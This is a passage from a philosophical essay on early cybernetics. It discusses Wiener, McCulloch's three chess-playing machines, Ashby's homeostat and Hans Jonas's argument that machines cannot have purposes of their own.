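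Wiener also did not think that machines with independent aims were the danger of his time. A Dominican friar named Dubarle had reviewed Wiener's earlier book in *Le Monde* and imagined a machine that would govern a state. Wiener answered that he feared the people who might use such a machine to control everyone else. He did not fear that the machine would take control by itself, because it was too crude to show even a thousandth of a human being's independent purposive behaviour.

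At the end of the chapter, Wiener warns that a decision-making machine that can't learn will be completely literal-minded, like the charm in a W. W. Jacobs story that grants a father's wish for money through his son's death. A machine that can learn is more like the genie in the bottle, because nothing obliges it to decide as we would have or in a way we would accept. This warning doesn't require the machine to have goals of its own. A machine whose learned decisions are unacceptable to us may be pursuing exactly the goal we gave it, or it may have drifted into another task, like the unconstrained chess player. Wiener doesn't suggest in either case that anything matters to the machine.

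### McCulloch's chess players

Six months after he had chaired Ashby's session, McCulloch gave a paper in New York that came much closer to a theory of machines with aims of their own. McCulloch, in *Toward Some Circuitry of Ethical Robots*, describes three machines that play chess equally well:

- The "naturally virtuous" machine has its parts connected in such a way that it can only make legal moves.
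- The "moral" machine has the rules in its program, like a person who received them from a religion or a tradition.
- The "ethical" machine starts with neither the rules nor any obstacle to breaking them. It has a circuit that makes it want to play and another that makes it try to win. It learns the rules because its opponents stop playing when it breaks them.

McCulloch calls only the ethical machine free, meaning that its makers have neither told it what it ought to do nor made it incapable of misbehaving. This freedom means that it can never be certain of the rules. In chess, it will probably conclude that nobody may move two pieces at once, and be proved wrong the first time an opponent castles, a legal move that shifts the king and a rook together. If its opponents cheat in a regular way, it will take the cheating to be a rule. But it can learn any other game that its society plays,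 and the other two machines can't.

McCulloch cites Ashby for the adaptive part of the design. As in the homeostat, failure disrupts an internal state and success leaves it unchanged, so this part needs little thought. The ethical machine must also remember which conduct led to which result. McCulloch gives an estimate of about 10¹³ bits for its memory, while the homeostat's uniselectors hold fewer than nineteen bits.

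The homeostat doesn't fit neatly into any of the three classes. Like the ethical machine, it finds acceptable behaviour by trial, and nobody tells it which setting to use. Like the naturally virtuous machine, it can't ignore its limits, since the relay closes whenever a needle goes too far. The environment can only make some settings unstable, and can't teach it new rules of the kind that chess players enforce.

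McCulloch's machine still has two aims it did not choose, playing and winning. In the abstract he admits that he has "supposed too much". He thinks the desire to play is enough if the opponent quits when a beginner makes too many losing moves, because the beginner will then learn what winning is and play to win.

This is the best example in any of these texts of a machine that acquires a goal. Nobody built in the desire to win, and the machine would acquire it through its dealings with others. The machine plays to win so that its opponents will stay at the board, so one may object that winning is only a means. Whether it is depends on how the machine stores what it has learned. If it kept trying to win against an opponent who never quit, winning would have become a goal in its own right, at least in the sense of something it seeks. McCulloch doesn't say which would happen. Even if winning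 did become a goal in its own right, it would have grown out of one that a designer supplied.

He thought the same was true of people. He ended by suggesting that we interpret a person's ethical conduct as that of a computing machine "with only two feedbacks determined", the desire to play and the desire to win. If he is right, nobody is the ultimate source of their own goals, and it would be unreasonable to demand that a machine be.

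McCulloch also answers the contrast between designers and natural selection. He reports von Neumann's proposal that a sufficiently complex machine could build others like itself, which could change as their surroundings changed. Quastler, who had questioned Ashby about random search, and one other person told McCulloch that the specification for such a machine might need no more information than a large protein molecule can carry. McCulloch suggests that we see ourselves as the product of robots "begotten of simpler robots", back to the primordial slime. A late descendant of such machines would have limits that no one had chosen. If a machine owned its goals only when no one had designed it, this descendant would own its goals and its first ancestor would not, even if their circuits were identical.

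The paper also distinguishes feedback circuits that lie wholly inside a machine, like the one that keeps a radio's volume steady, from those that run out through the environment to a target there. McCulloch says that without the second kind neither a man nor a machine would have purposes beyond "his internal rearrangement". The homeostat's circuits may be of either kind. If all four units make up the organism, the machine only rearranges itself, but if two of them stand for the environment, the circuit runs out through them and back. The operator decides how many units count as environment, and therefore whether the machine has purposes beyond rearranging itself.

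McCulloch did not think that a creature with its own goals must be able to rank them. He mentioned male rats, deprived of food and sex, that prefer food to sex, sex to avoiding a shock, and avoiding a shock to food. A nervous system of six cells is enough to produce such circular preferences. So the homeostat's four needles can have separate limits, with nothing ranking one above another, without this counting against the machine having its own goals.

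### Jonas's objection

The philosopher Hans Jonas argued, against the cyberneticians, that a machine can serve purposes but can't have any of its own, because nothing is at stake for it. An animal, he thought, has needs because it must keep turning matter from its surroundings into its own body or cease to exist, and its purposes come from those needs. He first stated this criticism in 1952, according to Sachs (2022), and published it the following year.

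The homeostat illustrates Jonas's point because it has no life to lose. Ashby could have switched it off on Friday and found the same machine on Monday. When a needle reaches the position Ashby called "lethal", a relay closes, but nothing dies. Jonas's objection also explains why a sheepdog, which does have a life to lose, can have goals of its own whatever its breeder had in mind.

Ashby's 1940 argument that unstable systems destroy themselves might serve as a reply, though it doesn't hold for the homeostat he built. In Malapi-Nelson's account of Ashby's theory, a machine that can't find a new equilibrium in time is destroyed, which would mean that existence is at stake for machines as well as animals. But with the homeostat's uniselectors disconnected and a bad setting, a needle can lie at the end of its trough all day without damaging the machine.

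Ashby could easily have built a homeostat whose existence depended on what it did. Suppose a timer burns out the wiring if any needle stays beyond 45° for a minute. At three seconds a trial, the machine would have twenty trials to find a stable setting. If one setting in a hundred is stable, it would have about an 18 per cent chance of surviving each time the operator reversed a connection. Yet few people would say that adding a timer had given the homeostat purposes of its own.

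Jonas could say that this machine, too, would last indefinitely if people left it alone, whereas an animal must stay active merely to remain what it is. This is a better criterion than the risk of destruction, but some cases don't fit it well. A candle flame must also stay active to exist, since it goes out when it stops melting the wax that feeds it, but we don't credit it with purposes. Some tardigrades, animals about a millimetre long or less, can dry out until they have no detectable metabolism and revive when they get wet. Their ability to stop for a while doesn't seem to be a reason to deny that they have needs.

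The best reply to Jonas is that "at stake" has two meanings. It can mean that a thing's existence depends on what it does, which we can observe and engineers can arrange. It can also mean that the outcome matters to the thing itself, which is closer to what we mean by a goal of one's own, but nobody can observe this from outside. Jonas thought that we recognise purposes in other living things partly because we are alive too. That may explain why we are confident that a dog has purposes but not that a homeostat does. It doesn't show that our confidence is correct, and it helps little with creatures or machines very unlike us.

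Later philosophers have tried to keep Jonas's conclusion without relying so heavily on our own experience. In *Life after Kant*, Weber and Varela (2002) combine his work with the theory of autopoiesis, according to which a living thing is a system that continually produces the parts that produce it. They believe this combination lets us go beyond Immanuel Kant, who held that we have to think of organisms as having purposes but can't establish that they do. Sachs departs further from Jonas, arguing that a scientific account of purposes should rest on biological organisation and that scientists should use the argument from experience very carefully, if at all.

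An account based on organisation has a clear advantage over Jonas's original one, because anyone can check whether a system makes and maintains its own parts. It would also explain what is wrong with the homeostat with a timer. The timer makes the machine's survival depend on its needles, but the needles do nothing to make or repair the machine. In an animal, blood glucose feeds the cells that regulate it, so those cells depend on keeping it within limits.

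A defender of Ashby could still ask why a system should own the goals it seeks just because it makes its own parts. A robot that manufactured its own spare parts would meet that condition, but people who doubted that the homeostat cared about its needles might also doubt that the robot cared about its parts. The homeostat doesn't meet even this condition, because someone has to replace its valves when they burn out.
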